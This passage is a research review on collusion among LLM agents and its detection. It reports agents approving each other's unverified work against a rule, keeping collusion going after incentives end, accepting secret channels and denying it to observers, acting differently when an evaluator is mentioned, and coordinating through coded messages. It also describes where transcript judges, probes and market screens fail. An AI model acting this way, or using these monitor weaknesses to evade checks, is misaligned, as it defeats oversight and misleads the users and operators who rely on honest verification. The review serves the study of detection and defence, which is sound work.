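### When talk and actions don't match

Some agents planned to collude but failed to do it, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". In the ticket setting, Kimi-K2 agents told to favour their coalition gained little from doing so. They still gained little when the researchers let them choose first, so they seem to have overlooked better tickets rather than lost them to teammates. A monitor that reads only messages would flag such a pair even though the agents did no harm.

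The opposite mismatch is hidden collusion, in which coalition advantage rises while the agents' talk looks innocent. Most of the 11 models in the table fit this description, since only two had a clear rise in the judge's score. However, the average effect on advantage is so uncertain that many of these cases may be luck. Distinguishing a pair that conceals its plans from one that happens to get good tickets would take more runs than this test had, or other evidence, such as a detector that uses the models' internal activations.

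A coalition may also benefit without lowering the team's total. In the hospital setting, Nakamura and colleagues instructed some coalitions to favour themselves discreetly. Those that included the provisioner came close to their best possible result, with a regret of 0.02 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, and overall regret stayed at the level of an honest team. Coalitions of department agents alone had a regret of 0.20 to 0.32 because they had fewer ways to influence the outcome. The provisioner's coalitions usually had a positive coalition advantage, so their gain may have come from their teammates' losses. An auditor who watched only the joint objective would have seen nothing wrong.

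Deceiving teammates did not reliably help colluders. In the ticket setting, telling a coalition to claim authority over the others, or to present its proposals as favours, sometimes more than doubled the coalition's own regret, because both members went for the same ticket. Kimi-K2 agents also gained a larger advantage when told simply to maximise the coalition's reward than when encouraged to manipulate. Each condition had only five seeds, so the details may not replicate.

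Nakamura and colleagues tested two countermeasures, and both worked. The first was a monitor that read the private messages of paired GPT-5.4-mini agents told to collude and reported suspicious ones on the public board. It cut coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. The second was used in the meeting setting, where colluders falsely claimed that a colleague was unavailable. Showing everyone the colleague's real availability reduced acceptance of the claim from 8 of 40 cases to none. However, the monitor would probably also flag two honest agents that were only trying to avoid duplicates, because it was told to flag any private agreement about who takes which task, whether or not it affects anyone else.

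### Agents that check each other's work

*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) studies pairs of agents whose feedback gives them a reason to break a rule. Each pair works through ten episodes and remembers all of them. In each episode, both agents do a task of their own, such as testing code or searching a database, and then judge whether the other's answer is right. The rule is that an agent may accept its partner's work only after receiving the complete log of the partner's tool calls. But logs typically run from 3,000 to 17,000 characters, and each agent can send only about 1,000 characters per episode, so the agents must reject each other's work to follow the rule. They then learn whether their verdicts were correct and earn 10 points for each correct verdict.

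An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept anyway. Luo and colleagues report that this happened at least once in 93.6% of runs across ten models. *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, an article about the study in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that joint acceptance occurred in 66% of all episodes and became the norm in 79% of runs. When Luo and colleagues rescored ten of the task sequences from the published transcripts, they found that Gemma 4 31B colluded in 14% of episodes and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 85%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved more of its tasks than any other model and colluded in 82% of episodes, so using a more capable model does not prevent collusion.

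Luo and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the reward. If the partner's answer is right with probability p, accepting it unseen earns 10p points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p), so the incentive to accept grows with the partner's competence. Agents running on Qwen3.6-27B, the model the researchers studied most closely, solved about 87% of their tasks, so accepting earned about 8.7 points on average and rejecting about 1.3. An agent that followed the rule and rejected the answer would therefore find, in most episodes, that its verdict was wrong.

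Punishing the acceptance of bad work is a poor remedy for the same reason. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, with an extra penalty k for accepting a wrong answer. Accepting unseen work still pays better as long as

k < (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

The penalty has to exceed about 11 at p = 0.87 and 36 at p = 0.95, so a team whose members rarely make mistakes would need a very large penalty for the few they do make.

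There were several routes to collusion. *Rzeczpospolita* describes three, each with the model that took it most often:

- The agents openly agreed to accept each other's work, as Gemini 3.7 Flash did in 90% of runs.
- One agent took the risk and earned the points, and the other followed, as in 62.5% of runs with GPT-5.6 Luna.
- Both agents concluded separately, without discussing it, that they could ignore the rule, as in 68% of runs with Claude Opus 4.6.

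The agents also wrote a private reflection after each episode. Luo and colleagues found that 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a reflection relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. Among agents that were still rejecting, 63.8% accepted in the next episode after such a reflection, compared with 11.4% after one that left the rule intact.

Not all of this is clearly collusion. When two agents separately decide to ignore the rule, they may be responding to the same feedback rather than coordinating. The rule also made honest agents reject good work, which helps nobody. But wrong approvals hurt users who rely on the checks. In runs by Luo and colleagues, 10.5% of the Qwen agents' verdicts under the message limit approved incorrect work.

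The agents may also have been unwilling to collude for points alone. *Rzeczpospolita* reports that when the researchers rewarded acceptance itself instead of correct verdicts, collusion by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero. This suggests that its agents broke the rule when they could justify it as giving the right verdict.

Agents can be trained to collude much less even when feedback makes collusion attractive. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with a separate reward that penalised agents for accepting work without the log, even if the work was right, and left the feedback inside the game unchanged. On ten task sequences held out of training, the share of collusive episodes fell from 65% to 1%, while task success barely changed (87.0% to 86.5%). The trained agents still accepted work in 92.3% of cases when the complete log arrived, about as often as before, so they had not simply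 learned to reject everything.

### What keeps collusion going

A pair that has learned to collude may keep doing so after the original reason is gone. Cahyono (2026) tested this in *Sticky Collusion*, a small single-author preprint, using a shorter version of the same game with only code-checking tasks and two rounds of messages. Each pair played until both agents had accepted without the log in two episodes. Cahyono then saved the pair's history and resumed it several times, making a different change each time. The study has 45 saved histories, 15 for each of three models, and 1,325 runs. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

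| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops with notice | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained penalty for each unverified acceptance | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| New partner, reward stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
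| New partner, reward continues | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Memory wiped, reward stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward seems to start collusion but isn't needed to sustain it. Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude, but pairs that had already begun colluding mostly continued after Cahyono announced that the reward had stopped. The penalty results also suggest this. Agents lost 10 points for each unverified acceptance, as much as a correct verdict earns, so accepting without verification could never score higher than rejecting. Agents that understood the change and were maximising their points would have stopped. But even with a message naming the violation, only GPT-6-Luna cut its collusion sharply.

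Replacing one agent ended joint acceptance only while the reward was off. Even then, the agent that stayed approved unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model, while the newcomer never did. With the reward on, the newcomer soon learned to approve it too. Among GPT-6-Luna pairs, collusion re-formed within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs when one colluder stayed, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. The Gemini model showed a similar difference (13 of 15 compared with 4 of 15), while DeepSeek pairs always colluded within five episodes, whether or not a colluder stayed. Collusion also re-formed in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer ran on a different model.

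The habit of colluding seems to be stored in the agents' memory. Wiping all of it ended collusion in every history, but deleting only part of it often didn't. Without the record of past messages, GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding, but Gemini still colluded in 45% of episodes and DeepSeek in all of them. Clearing the chat between two agents but leaving their notes and past verdicts may therefore change very little.

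The most effective remedy that left memory intact was to lift the message limit so that complete logs could get through, which made the rule possible to follow. When Cahyono did this and planted faults in one agent's work, former colluders accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, compared with none for agents whose memory Cahyono had wiped. The former colluders apparently still believed that summaries were good enough, but they stopped using them once they could read the logs.

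In exploratory tests with GPT-6-Luna, colluders also had 60 opportunities to lie to an auditor to protect a partner and never did. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong, they accepted the work in only 2 of 27 cases. Their collusion looks more like a habit of breaking one rule than a general willingness to cheat.

These results need replication. The 1,325 runs are far from independent because most of them branch from the same 45 histories. Cahyono also kept only pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes, which may make collusion look more persistent than it usually is. The effect of a notice may also depend on the task. In a pilot with database searches, telling GPT-6-Luna pairs that the reward had stopped reduced collusion to 1 episode in 25, compared with 56% of episodes on code tasks.

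### Would agents choose a secret channel?

*Colosseum* gave agents a private channel without asking whether they wanted one. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), the agents could choose. Zeng and Rudzicz offered one player in a four-player game either a secret channel to a partner or secret strategic hints for the pair, and described the advantage as unfair to the other players. The tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed. They used two games. *Liar's Bar* is a bluffing contest, while *Cleanup* is closer to teamwork because players compete for apples that grow only if someone keeps the shared river clean.

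Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer, but both often accepted when Zeng and Rudzicz left out "unfair" and similar language. Four newer models also responded strongly to the wording.

| Model | Channel, offer says unfair | Channel, neutral offer | Hints, offer says unfair | Hints, neutral offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
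| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

An explicit ethical warning reduced acceptance more consistently than the other changes Zeng and Rudzicz tried with the original twelve models. Acceptance fell to 0–16% in all the larger models, but three of the four smallest still accepted more than half the time. Adding a threat of disqualification or lost points lowered acceptance further in those three, to 33–65%. Removing the instruction to maximise survival and points had a large effect on only two models. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14% and DeepSeek-R1's to 24%, though GPT-4.1 still always took the channel.

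Mentioning an evaluator also changed the newer models' decisions. When Zeng and Rudzicz told GPT-5.6 Sol that an evaluator could inspect the decision, its acceptance of the openly unfair hints dropped from 68% to 36%. Claude Sonnet 5 refused even the neutral offers whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, including one that could not see the decision.

An agent that accepts the tool may not always be choosing to cheat. The game's designer offered it, and in a game about bluffing, an agent might reasonably treat using it as a legal move. When the offer no longer mentioned the designer, GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 52% and Qwen2.5-7B's fell to zero, though most models that had accepted before still did so nearly every time.

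The tools did harm the other players in tests with four small models. In *Cleanup*, players outside the alliance almost stopped cleaning the river once a secret channel was open, and their scores levelled off while the alliance kept earning. On a scale where 1 means equal rewards, equality was 0.67 with the channel and 0.94 without it.

An operator can't rely on asking agents whether they have such a channel. Zeng and Rudzicz asked the four newer models whether they had accepted a tool, after telling some agents that the observer could check the record and others that it would see only their public report. Claude Opus 5 always told the truth. Both GPT models sometimes denied accepting a collusive tool when told that the observer would see only their report, but never denied accepting a fair one. Claude Sonnet 5 denied accepting a collusive tool every time in that condition and often denied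 having fair tools too, so its denials are weak evidence of whether a tool was collusive.

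## What can be detected from bids and allocations?

The operator of a task market has a record of who bid what and who won, even if the agents never exchange a readable message. Competition authorities have long used such records to find cartels in public procurement, where firms bid for contracts much as the contractors in the example bid for tasks. They use screens, which are statistics that pick out tenders for a closer look. Most screens are based on one of five tests.

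| Test | Warning sign | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | Bids lie unusually close together | All bids in each tender |
| Rotation | Winners take turns more regularly than their costs explain | Bids, bidders' identities and dates over many tenders |
| Cost | Losing bids don't follow the bidders' costs | All bids, plus a guide to each bidder's costs, such as distance or workload |
| Price level | The winning bid is higher than honest bidders would charge | Prices, plus costs or prices from an honest period |
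| Response to undercutting | Rivals cut their bids after an undercut and later raise them again | Dated bids over many rounds, including some undercuts |

### Bids that are too close together

The usual measure of dispersion is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the bids in a tender divided by their mean. Suppose three contractors have costs of 60, 70 and 75, and each bids honestly by adding 5 to its cost. Their bids of 65, 75 and 80 have a mean of 73.3 and a sample standard deviation of 7.6, so the coefficient is about 0.10. If they instead form a ring and each bid 100, the coefficient is 0.

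Real cartels seldom submit identical bids, but their bids tend to vary less than those of competing firms. Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues found that after a bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation rose by more than 200%. Imhof and Wallimann (2021) compared colluding and competing groups of firms in *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats*. The coefficient of variation for colluding groups was half that for competing groups in Switzerland, and about a third in Italy and Japan.

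The normal coefficient also differed a lot between countries. In Switzerland, colluding groups averaged 3.4% and competing groups 6.8%. Competing groups in one of the other two countries averaged only 3.2%, so a threshold chosen for Switzerland would probably have flagged many honest groups there. In the remaining country, colluding groups averaged 10.1%, and the same threshold would probably have missed many cartels.

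Dispersion is an even worse guide when the contractors are copies of one model. Three honest copies with a cost of 60 will all bid 65, which also gives a coefficient of 0.

| Contractors | Costs | Bids | Coefficient of variation | Winner's margin over cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different, honest | 60, 70, 75 | 65, 75, 80 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Ring | 60, 60, 60 | 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Three copies, honest | 60, 60, 60 | 65, 65, 65 | 0 | 5 |

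Only the level of prices relative to cost distinguishes the ring from the honest copies. Mixing models, by contrast, increases dispersion. In the double auctions run by Agrawal and colleagues, asking prices varied more during the first third of a session when some sellers used GPT-4.1 and others used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the two models priced differently. The mixed sellers' total profit was no lower, averaging 638 compared with 603 for all-GPT sellers and 536 for all-Claude sellers, though the confidence intervals overlap. In a market of AI agents, dispersion may be a better indicator of which models the contractors use than of whether they collude.

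### Winners who take turns

A rota is easy to spot, but contractors can take turns for honest reasons. If three equally matched contractors won at random, the chance of a strict rota through nine tenders would be only about 1 in 3,300. But a contractor that has just won a large job is busy, so its costs go up and a rival with free capacity wins the next one.

*Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2022) separates collusion from cost differences by looking only at auctions where the winning and losing bids were very close. If the bidders are competing, narrow winners should be much like narrow losers. If the winners have typically gone longer without work, cost differences can't easily explain the pattern. The same comparison works for incumbents who keep winning the contracts they already hold.

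The test needs many close auctions, and it detects a lack of competition rather than harm. It would flag even the fair rota at 65, which costs the buyer nothing extra.

### Losing bids that were never meant to win

Once a ring has chosen a winner, its other members need to be sure of losing. Their bids, known as cover bids, are often close together and well above the winner's. Wallimann, Imhof and Huber (2020), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels*, measure this pattern by the relative distance, which is the gap between the two lowest bids divided by the standard deviation of the losing bids. Five honest bids of 65, 70, 75, 80 and 85 have a relative distance of 5/6.5, or about 0.8. A ring's bids of 100, 115, 115, 120 and 120 have a relative distance of 15/2.9, or about 5.2.

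Relative distance is unreliable when there are few bidders. The honest bids of 65, 75 and 80 have a relative distance of 2.8 because the two losing bids happen to be close. Even with better data, the evidence is mixed. Aaltio, Buri and colleagues (2023) studied two Nordic asphalt cartels and found clustered bids with an isolated winner in both. They also tried two published methods that use the distribution of bids. One correctly rejected competition in both markets, but the other gave a clearly higher probability of collusion in only one.

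Cover bids may also have little to do with cost. An honest contractor who has to travel far bids more than one nearby, but a cover bid only has to lose. In 1993, Porter and Zona used this kind of difference to show that suspected cartel members bid by different rules from other firms. Suppose A, B and C have costs of 60, 70 and 75, and it is A's turn to win at 100. B might bid 110 and C 105, even though C's costs are higher. One such reversal is not evidence of collusion, but over twenty tenders honest losing bids should mostly follow the order of costs, while arbitrary cover bids would do so only about half the time.

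Bajari and Ye (2003) developed a more general approach for bidders whose costs differ, testing whether a set of bids is consistent with competition. Imhof (2017), in *Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels*, applied two of these tests to a known cartel that included every firm and rigged every contract. Both tests often failed to reject competition, even when all the bids compared were cover bids, which are meant to lose. Passing them is therefore weak evidence that firms are competing. Such tests also need cost differences between bidders, which are absent if the contractors are copies with identical costs.

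### Is the price too high?

The buyer cares most about the price level, but it is hard to judge whether a price is too high because an authority can rarely observe a firm's costs. *A Variance Screen for Collusion*, by Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and Taylor, summarizes this objection to high-price screens as "compared to what?" A platform that hosts AI contractors may be better able to estimate costs, since it can log how many tokens each job takes. It would still have to allow for honest mistakes, such as those of the underconfident agents in Fradkin and Krishnan's auction, which bid high because they expected to fail.

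*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes auditing each seller on the data its own pricing algorithm collects. The audit measures calibrated regret, which is how much more the seller would have earned if, every time it chose a certain price, it had chosen some other price. A seller that competes well should have almost no calibrated regret. *Colosseum* uses a similar calculation of regret for teams.

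In the example, a ring member that always bids 100 earns 13.33 per round and could have earned 35 by always bidding 95, so its regret is 21.67. An honest contractor at 65 has a regret of 0. In the fair rota, a contractor gives up two rounds out of three. It could have earned 2.5 in each by joining the tie at 65, so its average regret is 1.67. In the rigged rota, a contractor could have earned 35 in each round it gave up, so its average regret is 23.33. Checking only whether regret is zero would flag both rotas, but the size of the regret distinguishes them.

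All these figures depend on a cost of 60. If a ring member could convince the auditor that its cost was 95, bidding 100 would look like its best option, and its regret would be 0. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) develops a more cautious version that uses the highest regret compatible with the data, but acknowledges that an algorithm can still pass by making its costs appear higher than they are.

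An auditor who doesn't know the sellers' costs can look at how they respond when one undercuts the others. The Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues punished a price cut and then returned to the high price, and *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) cites later work in which such programs did the same even when they could monitor each other only imperfectly. The return to the high price is better evidence of collusion than the punishment, because an honest seller may also match a rival's lower price. But if a ring is stable, nobody undercuts, so there are no responses to examine unless the operator stages an undercut to test for retaliation. This test would also miss many of the sellers in Lee's markets, who kept prices high while retaliating only about a fifth of the time.

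### From odd tenders to suspicious groups

In a contribution to the OECD's *Data Screening Tools for Competition Investigations* (2022), Switzerland's competition authority described a successful use of screens. The authority used only official bid summaries, which list the bidders, their locations and their prices. It flagged construction tenders in the canton of St. Gallen whose bids had a low coefficient of variation and a high relative distance, using thresholds from earlier cases. It then found a cluster of firms from one region that repeatedly bid in the same flagged tenders. A closer look at these firms suggested that they were rotating contracts, and the authority found no innocent explanation in the local market.

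The authority opened an investigation in 2013 and sanctioned the firms in 2016. Every firm the screen had identified was guilty. The screen missed two members of the cartel, one with no bids in the data and one with too few. This is a single case that the authority chose to report, so it can't establish how often screens flag honest firms. The method also relied on experience of earlier cartels, and there is little comparable experience with AI contractors.

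The contribution stresses that one odd tender is not enough to justify suspicion. When collusion is rare, most alarms are false even with an accurate screen. The contribution also reports that some machine-learning screens classify 90% to 95% of tenders or groups correctly. If a screen is right about 90% of tenders and 10 out of 1,000 groups of contractors collude, checking one tender from each group flags 9 colluding groups and 99 honest ones. If the buyer checks ten tenders from each group and acts only when the screen flags at least six, it catches almost all colluding groups and, on average, accuses fewer than one honest group.

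This works only if the screen's mistakes about an honest group are independent from one tender to the next. If three honest copies always bid 65, a screen for low dispersion will flag them in every tender. If 50 of the honest groups are like that, the buyer will accuse all 50 along with the 10 colluding groups, and five in six accusations will be false however many tenders it checks.

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in live auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, using 77,684 bids from 39 bidders over 24 days. After removing what public information could explain, the researchers calculated how closely the bids of each pair of bidders moved together. Many pairs with no known connection were closely correlated. To keep its false-alarm rate at 5%, a screen would have to ignore any correlation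 below 0.50 to 0.81, depending on which pairs the researchers excluded because they might share an operator. Collecting more data barely lowered this limit. Nobody has checked all of these pairs, so some may have been colluding, but in five of the most suspicious-looking pairs, both bidders belonged to the same operator, which is lawful.

Xu and colleagues also tested language-model agents from 19 developers in a simulated auction. After the researchers controlled for everything an auditor could observe, two agents running on the same model with different prompts had an average correlation of 0.053 (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078), while agents on different models had no correlation. The same-model correlation is real but small, and the bidders in the live auction were not language models, so it is uncertain how large the problem would be in a task market.

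One proposed alternative to searching for conspiracies is to count the independent decision-makers in a market. In one day of the blockchain data, bidding was about as concentrated as in a market with 15 equal bidders when each identity was counted separately. When identities were grouped by known operator, it was as concentrated as in a market with between four and five equal bidders. A buyer who counts identities may therefore greatly overestimate the competition.

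### Reviewers who trade favours

Large computer science conferences also use bidding to assign papers to reviewers. Reviewers say which papers they would like to review, and a program combines these bids with a measure of how well each reviewer's expertise matches each paper. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) studies human reviewers who recruit strangers on social platforms and agree to bid on each other's papers and give them inflated scores.

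At a single conference the promise is worthless. A reviewer who has been given the partner's paper gains nothing by inflating its score, because the favour in return depends on the partner's separate decision. But conferences recur every few months, and authors see the reviews of their own papers. If each partner cooperates until the other is caught cheating, the pair is stable when

δ ≥ (dπ + e)/b + c/(ρb).

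Here δ is the discount factor from one deadline to the next, including the chance that the partnership survives, and b is the value of an inflated review to the author who receives it. An inflated review takes extra effort e, and the conference detects it with probability d and imposes a sanction π. A reviewer gives up c by using a bid on the partner's paper, and the bid secures the paper with probability ρ.

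The condition has the same form as the one for the price ring, except that the defector is a reviewer who takes the favour without returning it rather than a contractor who undercuts. If b is 10, d is 0.1, π is 20, e is 1, c is 0.5 and ρ is 0.25, the pair needs a discount factor of at least 0.5. Doubling the detection probability d raises this to 0.7, and if d exceeds 0.35 no pair is stable, however patient. The condition somewhat overstates how stable collusion is, because it assumes that a reviewer notices when a partner fails to bid, whereas in practice a partner who never bid looks the same as one who bid and was unlucky.

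Language models make such pairs easier to sustain by reducing the effort e. In a simulated population, 68% of agents could sustain the arrangement when writing a convincing review took effort equal to 40% of b, and 92% could when it took 8%.

To test detectors, Xing and Brian simulated a conference with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers, 5% of whom colluded. They set each detector to flag 5% of honest reviewers and measured its F1 score. F1 combines recall, which is the detection rate, with precision, the share of flagged reviewers who really are colluding:

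F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table gives the range of scores over five ways of bidding collusively.

| Type of detector | Warning sign | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bid frequency | A reviewer's bids are oddly concentrated or off-topic | 0.000–0.127 |
| Dense groups | Reviewers bid on one another's papers more than shared topics explain | 0.069–0.216 |
| Cycles | Authors who are also reviewers form short circles of bids or assignments | 0.032–0.322 |
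| Text anomaly | A paper or review doesn't fit the reviewer's record | 0.030–0.085 |

These scores are poor. With 450 colluders and 8,550 honest reviewers, a 5% false-alarm rate means about 428 false accusations, so even a detector that caught every colluder would score only 0.68. Flagging reviewers at random would score 0.05, and several of the results are no better than guessing. The best result, 0.322, corresponds to catching about 37% of the colluders, with 28% of the accusations correct.

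The quality of the accepted papers would not reveal the collusion either. In the most damaging case with 5% of reviewers colluding, 70 honest papers lost their places, but the average quality of accepted papers fell by only 0.002, on a scale where quality has a standard deviation of 1. About 1,500 papers were accepted, so each replacement was on average about 0.04 worse than the paper it displaced. The harm fell almost entirely on the people who wrote the 70 displaced papers.

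No conference releases the data needed to check these results. Xing and Brian matched the size of the conference, its scores and its acceptance rate to published figures, but had to assume the value of a favour, the sanctions and the colluders' patience. They also assumed that colluders respond optimally, so real colluders may be easier to catch. They tested each type of evidence separately, and a detector that combined several might do better.

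### Collusion that leaves no trace

Some collusion cannot be detected from bids and allocations because an honest market could have produced the same record. For example, a buyer cannot detect a ring that has bid 100 from the start without finding out the bidders' costs or bringing in an outsider. If contractors divide the work so that each task attracts a single bid, there are no losing bids to compare and no dispersion to measure. Xu and colleagues prove that a test of one agent's bids, however long the history, cannot detect coordination that changes only how several agents' bids move together. An auditor with every agent's bids can detect such coordination in principle, but has to distinguish it from the correlation among honest bids.

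In teams, a coalition can take the better tasks without lowering the joint result, as some did in *Colosseum*'s hospital setting. An auditor could detect this only by working out what each member gained or lost. Mutual approval, in which two agents accept each other's work unchecked, is even harder to detect. If the work is correct, the tasks, verdicts and scores are the same as if the agents had checked it. The outcomes differ only when faulty work gets through. Until then, the evidence is in what the agents sent each other, such as whether each received the log it was supposed to check.

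## What can be detected from messages and model internals?

When bids and allocations look normal, an investigator can check the agents' messages. The simplest approach is to have another language model read the transcript and score it for collusion. An operator that runs the agents' models itself can also examine their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes. Both approaches have scored nearly perfectly in published tests, but some of those scores seem to measure something other than collusion.

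### Reading the transcript

A transcript judge is a language model that answers a question about a transcript on a set scale. In *Colosseum*, where agents' actions often didn't match what they said, the judge scored conversations from 0 to 5. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, used a finer scale. Their judges read a committee's public discussion and answered, for each member, whether it was secretly coordinating with others to push an option they had agreed on beforehand. The score is the probability the judge gives to "Yes". A judge that gives "Yes" a probability of 30% for one member and 10% for each of the others would answer "No" every time, but its scores still rank that member as the most suspicious.

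The committee members were Qwen3-14B agents. They discussed two options for four rounds and then voted. The evidence favoured one option, but in collusive episodes some members had private instructions to steer the group towards the other. Two judge models each detected collusion with an AUROC of 0.97 when they read the record after the vote, but only 0.67 when they read it before. At a threshold that flagged 1% of honest episodes, they caught 10% and 25% of collusion attempts before the vote.

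Public messages often give a judge little evidence of collusion. In one episode, a committee had to decide whether a state should fix security holes in its voting software before an election or accept the vendor's assurances. Two members agreed in private to play down the risk. One of them then told the committee that an attack would require "specific, non-trivial conditions", which an honest expert might also say. In 57% of collusion attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the outcome the colluders wanted before the vote.

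Text-based detection works better when colluders talk openly. Mohsin and Rahman tested a simple word-count classifier on the mutual-approval game of Shi, Zhang and Yang. It reached an AUROC of 0.89, which Mohsin and Rahman attribute to agents discussing the collusion in their channel. Rose and colleagues found almost no stated coordination in the same game. The difference may be because they generated their own runs and searched the agents' justifications and reflections.

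Coded messages are even harder to detect. Rose and colleagues tested judges on a card game in which one agent signals to another through ordinary-sounding remarks. Even strong Claude models couldn't tell collusive games from honest ones without examples of this kind of signalling. Given examples of a different kind of collusion, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 collusive games.

### From activations to an alarm

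A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Detecting collusion with one takes four steps:

1. While an agent writes a public message, the monitor records the activations at the last token (a word or part of a word) in several middle layers of the model. Each layer gives a list of thousands of numbers.
2. The researcher labels each list as coming from a colluder or an honest agent and fits a logistic regression, which finds the weighted sum of the numbers that best separates the two.
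3. The monitor applies the same weights to a new agent's activations. A higher result means that the agent's internal state looks more like a colluder's.
4. The monitor combines the agents' scores into one score for the group and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

The last step is difficult because the monitor doesn't know who might be colluding. Suppose four agents score 3.0, 2.8, 0.2 and 0.0. Rose and colleagues tested a rule called Peak Suspicion, which takes the highest score, 3.0. They also tested Deception Split, which subtracts the average of the bottom two scores from the average of the top two, giving 2.9 − 0.1 = 2.8. Deception Split works best when exactly two of the four agents collude.

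They also tested three less direct rules. The Asymmetry Probe feeds the mean and spread of the scores and the Deception Split into a second classifier. Sorted Concatenation orders the agents by score, joins their activations and trains a classifier on the result. Activation Alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are on average.

Mohsin and Rahman use a rule that doesn't assume how many agents collude. For every possible coalition C, it calculates

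(average score in C − average score of the others) / √(1/|C| + 1/number of others),

where |C| is the size of the coalition, and picks the coalition with the highest value. In the example, the top two agents give 2.8, while the top agent alone and the top three each give about 1.7, so the rule names the top two. For each size, the best coalition is always the highest scorers, so a group of ten requires only nine comparisons instead of more than a thousand.

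### How well probes transfer

Rose and colleagues built a benchmark, NARCBench, to test whether probes trained on one kind of collusion detect others. They trained the probes on Core, a set of 50 committee decisions in 17 fields such as hiring, medicine and auditing. Each four-agent committee met twice, once with two colluders and once with none. The researchers kept only the 36 of 50 collusive runs in which the colluders coordinated and both voted for the target.

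They then applied the probes, without retraining, to two unfamiliar sets, called Transfer and Stego. Transfer has six kinds of task, including code review, stock recommendations and news writing, and its agents often have different roles. Stego is the card game with coded remarks. The table gives the AUROC of the worst and best of the five combination rules.

| Model | Core | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|
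| Qwen3-32B | 1.00–1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The Core scores come from fields held out of training. The GPT-OSS-20B figures for Transfer cover only three of the six tasks, because its agents refused to collude in the others or colluded too poorly to count.

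No rule was best in every setting. With Qwen3-32B, Activation Alignment was perfect on the card game but no better than guessing on Transfer. An operator has to choose a rule before knowing what form collusion will take, so the low ends of these ranges matter as much as the high ends.

Detection on Transfer is also weaker than its AUROC suggests. With Llama-3.1-70B, the best rule caught only 38% of collusive runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That figure is uncertain because, as Mohsin and Rahman point out, no unfamiliar set has more than 36 honest runs, so a 1% rate allows no false alarms at all. Detection on Transfer was harder in a larger group. When Rose and colleagues used eight Qwen3-32B agents, two of them colluding, the best AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.64, though it stayed close to perfect on Stego.

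Unlike NARCBench, the mutual-approval game doesn't instruct any agents to collude, and it is closer to real teamwork. There, Sorted Concatenation had an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, while the other three rules did no better than guessing. These results are hard to interpret because Rose and colleagues counted an episode as collusive if even one agent accepted unverified work, which need not involve any coordination. Mohsin and Rahman also tested their own probe on this game without retraining it, and it scored exactly 0.50.

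### The words that colluders share

The Jacobian lens (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, translates an agent's activations into words, whereas a probe gives a score that doesn't indicate what the agent was thinking about. The lens estimates how a small change in a middle layer would affect what the model later writes, averaged over many prompts. This links each word in the model's vocabulary to a direction in its activations. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built by adding together at most 25 of these directions. The words linked to those directions are roughly the ones the model is disposed to write, even if it never writes them.

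Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, applied the lens to the large open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on NARCBench. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluders had a word connected with misrepresentation, concealment or remorse among their ten strongest in at least one of the layers examined, compared with 33 when the same agents had honest instructions. Words of remorse, such as "regret" and "apology", appeared in 51 colluders and 3 honest counterparts. In 35 of 50 collusive runs, the two colluders shared one of these words and neither honest agent had it. In 4 of 50 honest runs, some pair of agents shared such a word and neither of the other two had it.

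The gap between colluders and honest agents is probably inflated, because Molinari and Bettineschi built the word lists from words that were unusually common in the colluders' activations. The lists also include words like "biased" and "wrong", which would come up in many honest discussions of an audit.

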